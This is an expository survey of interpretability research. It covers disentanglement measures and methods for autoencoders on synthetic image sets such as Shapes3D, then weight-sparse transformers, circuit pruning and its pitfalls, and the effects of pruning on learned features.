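To check whether an autoencoder has learned the right concepts, researchers train it on pictures that a program draws from a known list of properties, called factors. Shapes3D, a widely used set, shows one object in a room. *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) lists its six factors: the hues of the floor, the wall and the object (ten values each), and the object's scale (eight), shape (four) and orientation (15). The set has one picture for every combination, 480,000 in all. The autoencoder trains on the pictures alone. Researchers then use the factors to test whether each bottleneck unit tracks just one of them, a property called disentanglement.

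### Measuring disentanglement

Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, define a measure called modularity that is simple enough to calculate by hand. For each unit, work out what fraction of the uncertainty about each factor disappears once you know the unit's value. Then divide the largest of these fractions by their sum. The result is 1 if the unit is informative about only one factor, and 1/*n* if it is equally informative about all *n*. If *R* is the average over all units, then

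modularity = (*R* − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)

Take the red and blue squares and circles, all equally common, and write colour and shape as 0 or 1.

| Units | Fraction of colour and of shape that each unit reveals | Modularity |
|---|---|---|
| Colour; shape | (1, 0); (0, 1) | 1 |
| Colour; colour + shape | (1, 0); (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Colour + shape; colour − shape | (0.5, 0.5); (0.5, 0.5) | 0 |
| One unit for each of the four combinations | (0.31, 0.31) for every unit | 0 |

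The fractions of 0.5 arise because colour + shape determines both properties when it is 0 or 2, which is half the time, and gives no information about either when it is 1.

A more common measure, the mutual information gap (MIG), comes from *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018). For each factor, it subtracts the fraction revealed by the second most informative unit from the fraction revealed by the most informative one, then averages these differences across factors. MIG can be misleading in studies of compression because, as *FAVAE* (2019) points out, strong compression can push every factor into a single unit, and MIG is then high. With the coloured shapes, one unit that takes a different value for each combination has a MIG of 1 and a modularity of 0. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) found that the measures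 do not always agree, so a score on one can't be compared with a score on another.

### Raising the price of information

The β-VAE is a variational autoencoder with β set above 1, which penalizes information in the bottleneck more heavily. The model keeps an extra nat only if that nat improves the reconstruction by at least β nats. *β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017) presented the method as a way to discover interpretable factors in raw images without labels. The paper reported significantly better disentanglement than earlier methods, and suggested choosing β with weak labels or by looking at the results.

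*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) shows the effect of a heavier penalty (a larger β) on an autoencoder for pictures of a single blob that vary only in its horizontal and vertical position. With β = 1, the autoencoder spread the position over four units, and a small change in one of them could make the blob jump or appear twice. With β = 150, it used two units and the blob moved smoothly. But the bottleneck also loses detail, so reconstructions get worse. *A Closer Look at Disentangling in β-VAE* (2019) derives this trade-off mathematically.

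Burgess and colleagues also studied which factors a model encodes first. They used dSprites, a set of images of white shapes on a black background, and gave a simplified model the true factors, each with adjustable noise. They let the total information rise from 0.5 to 25 nats during training. Below 5 nats, the model encoded only position. It began to encode scale at about 6 nats, and its reconstructions showed the right shape by 15.4 nats and the right rotation by 23.8. Position came first because drawing a shape a few pixels out of place gets many pixels wrong.

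This suggests why units might line up with factors. With independent noise, encoding factors that need different precision takes less capacity if they are kept in separate units, and position needs more precision than rotation, at least while capacity is limited. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* proves that rotating the bottleneck's axes doesn't change the idealised loss, and that the preference for certain axes comes from the restriction to independent noise, which researchers probably adopted to simplify the calculations.

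The experiment with the true factors doesn't show that an autoencoder discovers them, because the model was given them. The explanation also depends on pixels rather than meaning, so if a property matters to people but changes few pixels, the model would encode it last.

### A rotation that leaves the images unchanged

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can find the factors from unlabelled pictures unless it makes assumptions about them.

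Suppose one program picks a hue *c* and a size *s* independently, each from a bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1, and draws the object. Another program picks *u* and *v* from the same bell curve, sets

*c* = (*u* + *v*)/√2 and *s* = (*u* − *v*)/√2

and then draws the object in the same way. This is a 45-degree rotation, and a pair of independent bell curves looks the same from every angle. The second program's hues and sizes are therefore also independent, with the same spread, and both programs produce every picture equally often. Yet raising *u* alone changes both the hue and the size. An autoencoder with one unit for hue and one for size is disentangled if the first program drew the pictures and entangled if the second did, and no number of pictures can reveal which it was.

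The theorem covers any independent factors that vary continuously, not just those that follow a bell curve, because one can stretch each factor until it does, rotate the stretched factors, and undo the stretching. Locatello and colleagues conclude that disentanglement needs assumptions about both the learner and the data, which researchers should state, not that it is hopeless in practice. The β-VAE's independent noise is one such assumption, and it helps only when the factors differ in how much they change the picture.

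### Twelve thousand autoencoders

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models to test how well such assumptions work. They combined six methods, including the β-VAE, with six penalty strengths, seven image datasets and 50 random seeds, which determine the starting weights and other random choices in training. They scored the models with six measures of disentanglement.

On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% was due to the random seed. With a favorable seed, a poor setting often scored higher than a good setting did with an unfavorable one.

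This matters more because researchers seem to need the true factors to pick out the good runs. No score computed without labels, including reconstruction error, reliably identified them. Settings that had worked well on one set of images did at least as well as a randomly chosen model 59% of the time on another set, compared with roughly 50% by chance. That weakens the original claim for the β-VAE, since choosing β with weak labels or by eye brings in the supervision that the method was supposed to avoid.

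Locatello and colleagues also tested whether disentangled codes make later learning easier. They divided a classifier's accuracy after 100 labelled examples by its accuracy after 10,000, and found that higher disentanglement didn't reliably improve this ratio. They caution that few of their models were well disentangled, so the result might differ for models that are.

Galperin and Köthe (2026), in *From Core to Detail*, trained models on small photographs of faces and counted how many units came out nearly the same when they retrained a model with a different random seed. Tuned β-VAE variants reproduced at most about 16 of their 32 units. Galperin and Köthe's own network reproduced 121 of its 2,352 units, or 154 after longer training. Each picture also consists of 2,352 numbers, so the network has no bottleneck during training. Instead, a penalty encourages different units to change the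 picture in perpendicular directions, a property that variational autoencoders get indirectly from noise. Without the penalty, the same network reproduced no units, so the repeatable units came from the perpendicular directions and did not require compression.

However, repeatable units are not necessarily meaningful. Principal component analysis reproduced about 650 directions on the same faces because it has only one solution. On Shapes3D, the network that did well on faces had a MIG of 0.15, compared with 0.22 for the β-VAE and 0.35 for the best variant, although it did better on another measure.

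### Codes with few allowed values

Hsu and colleagues limited each unit of their autoencoder's code to ten values. Training adjusts these values, and the encoder rounds to the nearest one. This discourages rotated codes, because if two factors each take ten evenly spaced values, their sum takes 19, too many for one unit to store exactly. They also used unusually strong weight decay, guessing that the simplest mapping from such a grid to the pictures would be close to the drawing program's own.

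On Shapes3D, modularity was 0.95, compared with 0.59 for the β-VAE and 0.41 for an ordinary autoencoder. Without weight decay, it fell to 0.69. This drop is some of the most direct evidence so far that a penalty on the weights can help separate concepts, but the rounding was necessary too. *Tripod* (2024) added two further assumptions to the rounding and reached an average modularity of 0.78 on four benchmarks.

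Hsu and colleagues say they do not really understand why the method works so well. They also worry that it suits the benchmarks too neatly, because the factors in these images, like the units, take a limited number of values.

*Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) uses a theorem that allows continuous factors. Suppose objects just below a certain size are common and objects just above it are rare, whatever their colour. Smoothly mixing size with colour can bend the boundary where the frequency drops but can't remove it, so a learner can look for axes that straighten it. The theorem guarantees only that the learner can tell which side of each boundary an object is on, not its exact size. On Shapes3D, the resulting method scored 80 out of 100 for disentanglement, compared with 70 for the β-VAE. However, the researchers used the true factors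 to choose the settings, so this does not solve the selection problem that Locatello and colleagues found.

### Finding digits without being told where they are

Sparling is a method that makes activations extremely sparse. *SPARLING* (Gupta, Bastani and Solar-Lezama, 2023) tests it on noisy pictures of three to six different digits arranged in a rough circle. The network has to list the digits anticlockwise, starting with the smallest. It isn't an autoencoder, because it is trained to produce the correct list rather than to reproduce the picture. The training labels don't specify where the digits are or what each one looks like.

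The network's middle layer has ten channels, each with one unit per pixel of the 100 × 100 image, so it has 100,000 units. A perfect code would need only one active unit per digit. Sparling sets every activation below a threshold to zero, and gradually raises the threshold as long as the network stays accurate. By the end, about five units in 100,000 were active, close to the minimum. After the researchers matched the channels to the digits, the active units identified the correct digit 98.84% of the time. The network got 97.42% of the lists right.

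With an L1 penalty, either the activations stayed much denser or the accuracy fell to nearly zero. Starting with extreme sparsity also failed, because the network got almost no training signal.

In the autoencoders that Ayonrinde and colleagues trained on handwritten digits, extreme sparsity had the opposite effect, producing units that looked like whole training images. One likely reason for the difference is that each of Sparling's units takes input from only a window of 17 × 17 pixels, so it cannot store a whole picture. Gupta and colleagues also chose ten channels because there are ten digits. In a later version, they prove that training on the final answers alone can be enough to identify such intermediate concepts if the concepts are sparse and local and certain other assumptions hold. Many concepts, such as the lighting in a room, are not local.

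### Fixing red in place

A more direct solution is to decide in advance where the network should represent a concept. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, did this with an autoencoder whose input is a single colour, given as amounts of red, green and blue. About 83 of some 96,000 training examples were labelled "red", and a penalty pulled their representations towards the first axis of the middle layer. Another penalty kept the representations of different colours from being too close together.

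Removing the red component from the activations raised the error on pure red from 0 to 0.28, close to the 0.25 expected if the network drew grey instead. Lime and purple didn't change. Permanently deleting the weights for the first axis was less precise, because it destroyed cyan along with red. Fraser and Wielopolski fixed this by also pushing all colours away from that axis, most strongly early in training, so that only red ended up there. In their 2026 ICLR poster, they report that similarity to red then explained 98% of the variation in the damage, up from 37%.

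These figures come from the most selective of 60 training runs, although all 60 put red in the intended place. The result shows that a few labels can determine what the theorem leaves undetermined. It provides little evidence for compression, because the middle layer has four or five numbers, more than the three in the input.

### Cutting the number of active units

In *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification*, Roy, Misra and Singh (2026) tested whether interpretable features survive a sharp cut in the number of active units. They attached sparse autoencoders to a variational autoencoder and reduced the active units from 500 to 50 during training. By the end of training, 34% of the units were dead on dSprites and 63% on Shapes3D, while the mutual information gap (MIG) stayed roughly stable. They call this an "interpretability collapse" and consider it intrinsic to sparsity.

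The design can't support that conclusion. MIG measures the variational autoencoder's ten units, while the dead units are in a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 units, so the two results concern different layers. A dead unit also doesn't mean that a feature was lost. Shapes3D has only 57 factor values in total, so an autoencoder with thousands of units may not need most of them.

The number of specialised units, those with a lot of information about one factor, would be more relevant, but the paper reports conflicting counts for dSprites. With 50 active units, one table lists 1,188 specialised units and another lists 328. The second table lists 1,188 as the count before the cut, so it is unclear whether the number fell at all. For Shapes3D, it fell from 905 to 328, which is still almost six for every factor value. A sound test would have to check whether each factor value still had its own unit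 after the cut.

### From rendered shapes to photographs

Synthetic pictures are useful for finding methods that fail. If a method can't separate six independent factors when every combination is present and there is no noise, it has little chance with photographs, where properties tend to occur together and some combinations are missing. The large comparison is convincing because the methods were unreliable even under these unusually favourable conditions.

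Success is harder to interpret than failure, because the images may satisfy a method's assumptions by construction. Hsu and colleagues also tested their autoencoder on MPI3D, a benchmark of images of a real robotic apparatus. Its modularity was 0.95 on Shapes3D and 0.61 on MPI3D, compared with 0.59 and 0.45 for the β-VAE. The robot images still have a known list of factors, which most photographs do not.

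Even in synthetic pictures, the "true" factors are partly the programmer's choice. A program could draw exactly the same pictures by specifying an object's position as its distance and angle from the centre instead of its horizontal and vertical coordinates, but an autoencoder that scored perfectly against one list of factors would score badly against the other. Faces have no such list, so Galperin and Köthe named units "head pose" or "eye gaze" after looking at what each one changed in the picture. They describe these interpretations as tentative.

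## Language models trained with few non-zero weights

Nobody has a list of the true concepts behind Python code or English stories, so researchers can't score a language model the way they score an autoencoder on rendered shapes. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues trained small language models in which nearly every weight had to be zero. They instead evaluated the models by choosing some simple tasks the models could do and examining how large and how readable the circuit for each task was.

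This applies the compression half of the proposal to a whole network. It applies the other half, simple data, only in part. Of the 35 billion tokens of Python code in the training set, 10 billion came from deliberately simple and repetitive programs. The researchers hoped these programs would make circuits easier to find in small models, but they didn't test whether they did.

### Keeping only the largest weights

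A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each position in the list is a channel. Feed-forward layers read from and add to each token's list separately, while attention layers move information between tokens. Each attention layer has several heads, which each compute a query, a key and a value for every token. For each token, a head compares the query with the keys of that token and the ones before it, then returns an average of their values, weighted towards the best matches.

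Most of the models had eight layers and 2,048 channels. After each training step, the program applied a top-k rule to the weights, keeping the largest in every matrix and setting the rest to zero. All the weights could be non-zero at the start, and the number allowed fell over the first half of training. A zeroed weight could return if a later step made it large enough. By the end, the sparsest models had one non-zero weight in 1,000. A second top-k rule enforced the mild limit on activations. Gao and colleagues also tried a smooth approximation of the L0 penalty, but it gave slightly worse predictions at every level of sparsity.

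We can expect readable units for the same reason as in the table of codes for coloured shapes. If a model spreads one concept over ten channels, every neuron that uses the concept needs ten non-zero weights instead of one. Giving the concept a single channel therefore saves weights, which matters when the model can have only a few that are non-zero.

The researchers deliberately kept one component dense, a table with an entry for every pair of tokens in the 2,048-token vocabulary, about 4.2 million in all. The table adjusted the score of each possible next token according to the current one. Without it, the sparse weights would have had to memorise how often each token follows another, because no shorter rule captures this information. The table left the few non-zero weights for everything else.

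### Cutting out a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. In one, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must follow a variable's name with `.add` if the variable holds a set and with `+=` if it holds a string.

To find the circuit for a task, the researchers divided the model into nodes. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. An edge is a non-zero weight that connects two nodes. The researchers gave each node an adjustable number called a mask. If the mask was positive, the node worked as usual. Otherwise, they fixed the node's activation at its average over the training data, which is called mean ablation.

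Training then adjusted the masks to minimise the task error plus a penalty for each node kept, while the model's weights stayed fixed. Like L0, an on-off switch has no slope, so the program used the slope of a smooth curve instead. A search then found the smallest number of nodes that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. The researchers repeated this process 256 times for each model and task to find good settings.

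### Sixteen times fewer edges

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that had similar pretraining loss, meaning that the two predicted ordinary code about equally well. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller on average. Performance on a task collapsed when they ablated its circuit and left the rest of the model intact, which shows that the circuit was necessary for the task.

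Part of the 16-fold difference probably comes from the unit of measurement. The masks select nodes, but the reported size is the number of edges. Ten nodes that feed ten others have 100 edges in a dense model, even if most of those edges hardly matter, and only a handful in a sparse one. Circuits in dense models can look fairly small when researchers count neurons instead. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 feed-forward neurons were enough to control an ordinary model's behaviour on a standard test of subject–verb agreement.

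With the total number of weights fixed, making a model sparser shrank its circuits but worsened its predictions. Widening the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. A wider model has more ways to arrange the same number of connections, and fewer connections per neuron. Describing it takes slightly more bits, because there are more possible positions for each non-zero weight. As with wide sparse autoencoders, the more readable model has more units and fewer connections per unit. Training on more data improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

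Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, and scattered non-zero weights don't form blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits for block multiplication can do about 989 trillion operations per second, and everything else on the chip about 60 trillion. The researchers conclude that sparse models are unlikely ever to reach the level of the best dense ones. They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, which was still a challenge in November 2026, according to Barez and colleagues.

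### How the model closes a string

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges, which is small enough to describe in full. In the text `print("hello`, the opening bracket and quotation mark form one token, and the model must predict whether `")` or `')` comes next.

1. The token for the opening quotation mark writes to the residual stream. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a plain-language account of the work, explains that single and double quotation marks use different channels.
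2. Two neurons in the first feed-forward layer combine these channels. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects a quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
3. An attention head in a later layer uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. The final token's query is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.
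4. A positive result raises the score of `")`, and a negative one raises the score of `')`.

The words inside the string don't interfere because the opening quotation mark receives almost all of the attention. In a hypothetical example where the query and key give the quotation mark a matching score of 8 and each of nine other tokens a score of 0, the mark receives e⁸/(e⁸ + 9), or 99.7%, of the attention. The head's output is then almost exactly the type of the opening mark.

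Gao and colleagues checked parts of this account on ordinary code as well as on the task. Replacing the query with a constant raised the model's overall loss by less than a fifth as much as removing it did, so treating the query as constant is a good approximation on ordinary code too. One of the head's outputs was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. They say they chose this output as an example because it was unusually clean. The main components of the circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and the task uses only nine of them.

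### A predicted failure on long lists

The bracket task gives stronger evidence, because the explanation of the circuit predicted a mistake. The model has to close a Python list with one square bracket if the list is flat and two if it is nested. One attention head reads a signal that marks opening brackets. Its query is almost zero, so it attends nearly equally to every token and outputs the average of the signal over the text. A second head raises the score of the double bracket if this average is above a fixed threshold.

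Averaging is an unreliable way to count opening brackets because the average also depends on the length of the list. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets among ten tokens averages 0.2, and a flat list with one averages 0.1, so the model gets both right. But if the nested list grows to 40 tokens and still has two opening brackets, its average falls to 0.05, and the model will probably close only one of them.

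The unpruned model made this mistake on long lists, as predicted, and its errors tracked the activation of the channel that carries the average. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Gao and colleagues also put an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a flat list, and the model closed the list with two brackets, again as predicted. The account meets the highest of the six standards that Shi and colleagues set for claims about features, since it predicted the results of experiments it wasn't fitted to.

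The diagram of the bracket counter leaves out some attention channels and 48 neurons in a later layer, which together have another 1,217 edges. The researchers also rescaled two activations by hand to make up for parts they judged redundant. They examined only three tasks this closely, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. For the third task, tracking whether a variable holds a set or a string, they could give only a partial account. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the program defines its type, and a later head uses the name to find that place again.

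### Units that stayed mixed

On harder tasks, Gao and colleagues still found concepts spread over several nodes that also had other functions, although much less than in dense models. They suggest that a little superposition may be useful to a model, or that their models were too narrow, with thousands of channels compared with the millions of units in large sparse autoencoders.

Many nodes also carry information in how strongly they are active, so explaining one means accounting for its strength as well as for when it is on. The researchers tested how much this mattered by forcing every node in a circuit to take one of two values. Many circuits still worked, and the restriction usually did less harm in wider models. But at a fixed width, it did less harm in models with *more* non-zero weights, although their circuits were larger. So making the weights sparser improved one reasonable measure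 of interpretability, circuit size, but worsened another, how well circuits work with two-valued nodes.

### Bridges to a dense model

Since sparse models are so inefficient, the method would be more useful if it could explain existing dense models. Gao and colleagues made a first attempt by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" between them before every attention and feed-forward layer. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and a decoder that converts them back, so it is a sparse autoencoder whose middle layer is the sparse model's residual stream.

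Training optimized the bridges for accurate translation. It also optimized hybrids, which began computing in one model and switched to the other through a bridge, to match the dense model's final predictions.

The researchers then took the sparse channel that records the type of quotation mark, changed it from "double" to "single", and sent the change across the bridge. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quotation mark rose steeply. In a second test, they changed a channel that marks lines beginning with words such as `if` and `while`, which must end in a colon. This made the dense model more likely to write a colon, but the effect was weaker.

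These are two hand-picked channels in four-layer models. The edits show that the dense model has directions with roughly the right effects, but not that it computes those directions with the same circuit as the sparse model.

### Small circuits that the model doesn't use

In February 2026, Jacob Drori published a replication with sparse and dense models trained on simple English stories. He tested them on three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names, and ending a sentence with a full stop or a question mark. Drori counted nodes instead of edges, so his results can't be due to edge counting, which might partly explain the 16-fold figure. On the two pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one at the same loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference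 was smaller. The circuits also looked readable.

Drori then invented a nonsense task in which the right answer was "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. There was no reason for a model to learn this rule, yet pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that got more than 95% of the answers right. The real pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes, but 30 is still very few.

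Counting bits makes this less surprising. The prompts used only ten names, so a table that sorts them into two groups takes 10 bits. Choosing which nodes to keep, say 30 out of 10,000, takes about 291 bits. The choice of nodes can therefore hold far more information than the task requires, and searching for a good mask works a lot like training. A mask can even create interpretable units in a network with untrained weights. *Concept-Monitor* (2023) repeatedly pruned an image network and reset the remaining weights to their random starting values. Some neurons then responded to simple concepts such as colours.

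Circuits for the real tasks also had problems, because pruning changed how parts of the model worked. In the full model, one attention head attended to the name to choose a pronoun. After pruning, the head had no queries or keys, so it attended to every token equally. It worked only because its remaining values were close to zero for everything except names. Other nodes represented different things after pruning. One went from being positive for male names to being negative for female names, and another detected questions only after pruning.

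The clearest failure came from the task with two names. In "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged …", the right answer is "him", for Leo. Drori pruned the model using only sentences with one male and one female name. A circuit can get these right by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on same-gender sentences, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of those circuits got the same-gender sentences almost entirely wrong.

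This is the same problem as training a layer on data where every square is red, and here training for a small circuit favours whichever rule needs fewer nodes.

### Making the pruning honest

Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, and says the results have little bearing on whether sparse training itself is promising. For most of the work, he set deleted nodes to zero, which is harsher than mean ablation, because this usually gave smaller circuits. In hindsight, he thinks mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though larger ones, with about 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name.

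The criticism applies more to the 16-fold figure, which depends entirely on pruning, than to the predicted failure on long lists, which Gao and colleagues confirmed on the unpruned model. They acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter test, in which deleted nodes take values from other randomly chosen inputs instead of staying at their average.

Another source of error is normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each layer. Deleting most of the nodes shrinks the stream, so normalisation amplifies what remains, and a few nodes can produce an effect that requires many nodes in the full model. When Drori held the scaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger. They handled the same-gender sentences better in his larger model but worse in a smaller one.

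Pruning deletes all the unwanted nodes at once, so it can choose deletions whose errors cancel. If one node pushes towards "he" and another pushes equally hard towards "she", deleting both looks harmless. Work on splitting dense weights into rarely needed parts faced a similar problem, and it offers a remedy, which is to delete a random subset each time. This will sometimes remove only one of the two nodes and expose the error. A stricter version has an adversary choose the most damaging subset. The adversary must choose one subset for a whole batch of inputs, so that it can't exploit noise in single examples.

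In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) corrected two of the problems in circuits for an image classifier. Each circuit had to reproduce the model's decisions about one class, including its mistakes, and normalisation could not amplify the remaining nodes. Zhang tested the circuits by removing 70% of the model's weights, which hurt its accuracy, and then restoring only the removed weights inside the circuit for a given class. This undid 93% of the damage to the classes' scores, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%. Circuits found with masks can therefore identify what a model depends on. But the average circuit contained 15% of the model's 74,160 nodes, or about 11,000, far too many for a person to read.

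Comparisons between circuits are also sensitive to method. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers with up to 90% of their weights at zero to predict the next step in short logical proofs. The ten most important attention heads in a dense model and a sparse one overlapped heavily, but the overlap fell sharply when they broke ties between equally important heads at random. The overlap between groups of connections was low, and sometimes close to chance. These results cast doubt on the hope that sparse models will reveal circuits that dense models share.

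Sheng and Fu studied a sparse model on proofs that needed a single rule and proofs that combined several. They ablated the nodes that belonged to the circuit for a combined proof but not to the circuits for its separate rules. Accuracy on combined proofs fell, while accuracy on single rules was mostly preserved. This is what one would expect if the model reuses its circuits for single rules and adds some nodes to combine them.

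### Testing one weight at a time

A circuit describes a model's behaviour on one task, but a weight in that circuit may do something quite different outside that task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a short description can specify when a single weight matters across ordinary text.

They deleted one weight, found the places in the text where the model's predictions changed most, and gave these to a separate language model. It wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at what the places had in common, such as "the token is `import` or `from`". To score a function, they measured the first model's loss in four conditions: with the weight intact (*a*), deleted (*b*), restored only where the function was true (*c*), and restored only where the function was false (*d*).

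recovery = 1 − (*c* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*)

inverse = 1 − (*d* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*)

score = the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse

Suppose the loss is 2.0000 with the weight and 2.0010 without it. Restoring the weight where the function is true lowers the loss to 2.0001, so recovery is 0.9. Restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.0008, so inverse is 0.2 and the score is 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if the score is at least 0.75 and the function is true for no more than half of the text. A function that was true for a random half of the text would score about 0.5.

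The best of 100 guesses may fit by luck, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim scored it again on new text. For the strictest measure, they used ten separate samples and counted a weight only if its average score was high and reliably above chance. They tested one sparse model from Gao and colleagues, one sparse and one dense model from Drori, and the small dense model Pythia-70m. The table shows the percentage of non-zero weights that passed.

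| Model | Original text | New text, one test | New text, strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The abstract gives a different range, 12 to 31%, for the share of weights in a sparse model that have a single short description, but nothing in the rest of the paper produces those figures. They fall between the results of the single test (17.2 and 35.3%) and those of the strictest test (9.6 and 15.0%). The introduction mentions up to 20–30%, but only for weights with a large effect on the loss. The strictest test's figures are the safest to use because they have a clear definition and exclude lucky guesses.

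Drori's two models make the fairest comparison because they have the same design and training text, and the sparse model's rate is about six times the dense model's. Some of this gap could arise because most of a dense model's weights have tiny effects, which are hard to measure. But Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found the same ordering of models among weights with effects of similar size. The percentages depend heavily on which language model writes the descriptions, and changed by up to 30 percentage points when they tried others, but the ordering stayed the same.

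Most of the descriptions list a few tokens, and they specify when a weight matters but not what it computes. Some add detail that a neuron's overall activity doesn't show. For example, a neuron in the Python model responds to numbers, and its nine input weights include separate ones for numbers of one, two and three digits. A weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when the description could mention only the current token, and 0.83 when it could refer to the previous eight. So some of the weights that failed may have a clear role that these short functions can't express.

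The paper also counts zero weights as interpretable, so it says that most of a sparse model's parameters have an explanation. This is true but not very informative, because a network with no connections would be fully understood by the same standard.

### Few active neurons instead of few weights

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) left the weights dense and limited activations instead. Its five-layer model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward layer and allows only eight to be active for any token. A language model described each of 100 neurons, then used the descriptions to judge whether each neuron would be active on new text. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss and 66.7% for a dense model of the same width, so the extra width explains only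 a little of the gain.

They then trained a narrower dense layer to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse ones. Because the two layers do nearly the same job, this is an unusually direct demonstration that reducing the number of units in a layer can destroy readable ones. A sparser layer must be moderately wider to keep the loss the same. According to a formula fitted to 35 models, cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires a layer about 2.3 times as wide. However, all 35 models were tiny and started from the same random seed.

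### Sparse attention in a finished model

Researchers can also make a model sparse after training it. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained existing models further to use fewer links between tokens. In each attention head, every pair of tokens has a gate that is open or closed, depending on the query and key. Training minimises the number of open gates while holding the loss close to a target. The pressure to close gates increases when the loss is below the target and eases when the loss rises too far.

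In GPT-2, only 0.22% of the links stayed open, and the loss rose from 3.48 to 3.50. In OLMo-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, 0.44% stayed open and the loss rose from 2.24 to 2.29. When GPT-2 copied a sequence of letters, 9 attention heads in the sparse model explained 90% of its preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original model. Across other tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links.

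As with weights, the reduction in links is partly automatic, because most of the links are already gone. The reduction in heads is better evidence. Draye and colleagues ranked the heads one at a time instead of training a mask, so they were much less likely to find a circuit that wasn't there. But for each model they reported whichever kind of ablation gave the smallest circuits, and Drori had come to regret choosing an ablation method that way.

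The method scales much better than weight sparsity but compresses less, since the weights stay as dense as before. It simplifies the paths information takes, but the feed-forward layers remain as entangled as in any other model.

### Pruning an ordinary network

The least compute-intensive way to get a sparse network is to train a dense one and remove its smallest weights. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) tested whether this makes individual units more readable. They pruned ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, by 20% at a time, retraining it from an early stage after each round. They counted a unit as readable if the parts of a picture that activated it overlapped enough with the parts people had labelled with a concept, such as a texture or an object.

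The number of readable units stayed about the same until only about 17% of the weights were left, then fell gradually along with accuracy, so removing surplus weights did not make the network more readable. After 89% of the weights had been removed, nearly 80% of the originally readable units were still readable, and about 70% of those still responded to the same concept.

Zhang found much the same for circuits. Pruning a vision transformer made its weights more modular, meaning that they split more cleanly into groups with few connections between them. After 70% pruning, the circuit for each class had about a third as many weights, but only because the whole network had fewer. As a share of the model's nodes, the circuits grew slightly, from 15.0% to between 15.6% and 15.9%. Zhang also retrained a dense copy without pruning it, and this alone changed most measures of neurons and features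 at least as much as 70% pruning did. Comparing a pruned and retrained network only with the original could easily lead researchers to attribute those changes to pruning.

In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) tracked which features of language models survive pruning. They fitted sparse autoencoders before and after pruning and looked for matching directions. Rare features survived far more often than common ones. When they removed the smallest 30% of weights from Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, 76% of the rarest features had a match afterwards, compared with 15% of the most common. If pruning reduced a network to its general concepts, one would expect common features to survive more often.

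Rare features may instead match before and after pruning because both autoencoders seem to have been trained from the same random seed. Training rarely adjusts a unit that is rarely active, so both copies may have stayed close to the same random starting point. Two autoencoders trained on the same model from different seeds shared fewer than 4% of their features. The study also measured whether features survived pruning, not how readable they were, and the surviving features affected the model's output no more than the lost ones did.

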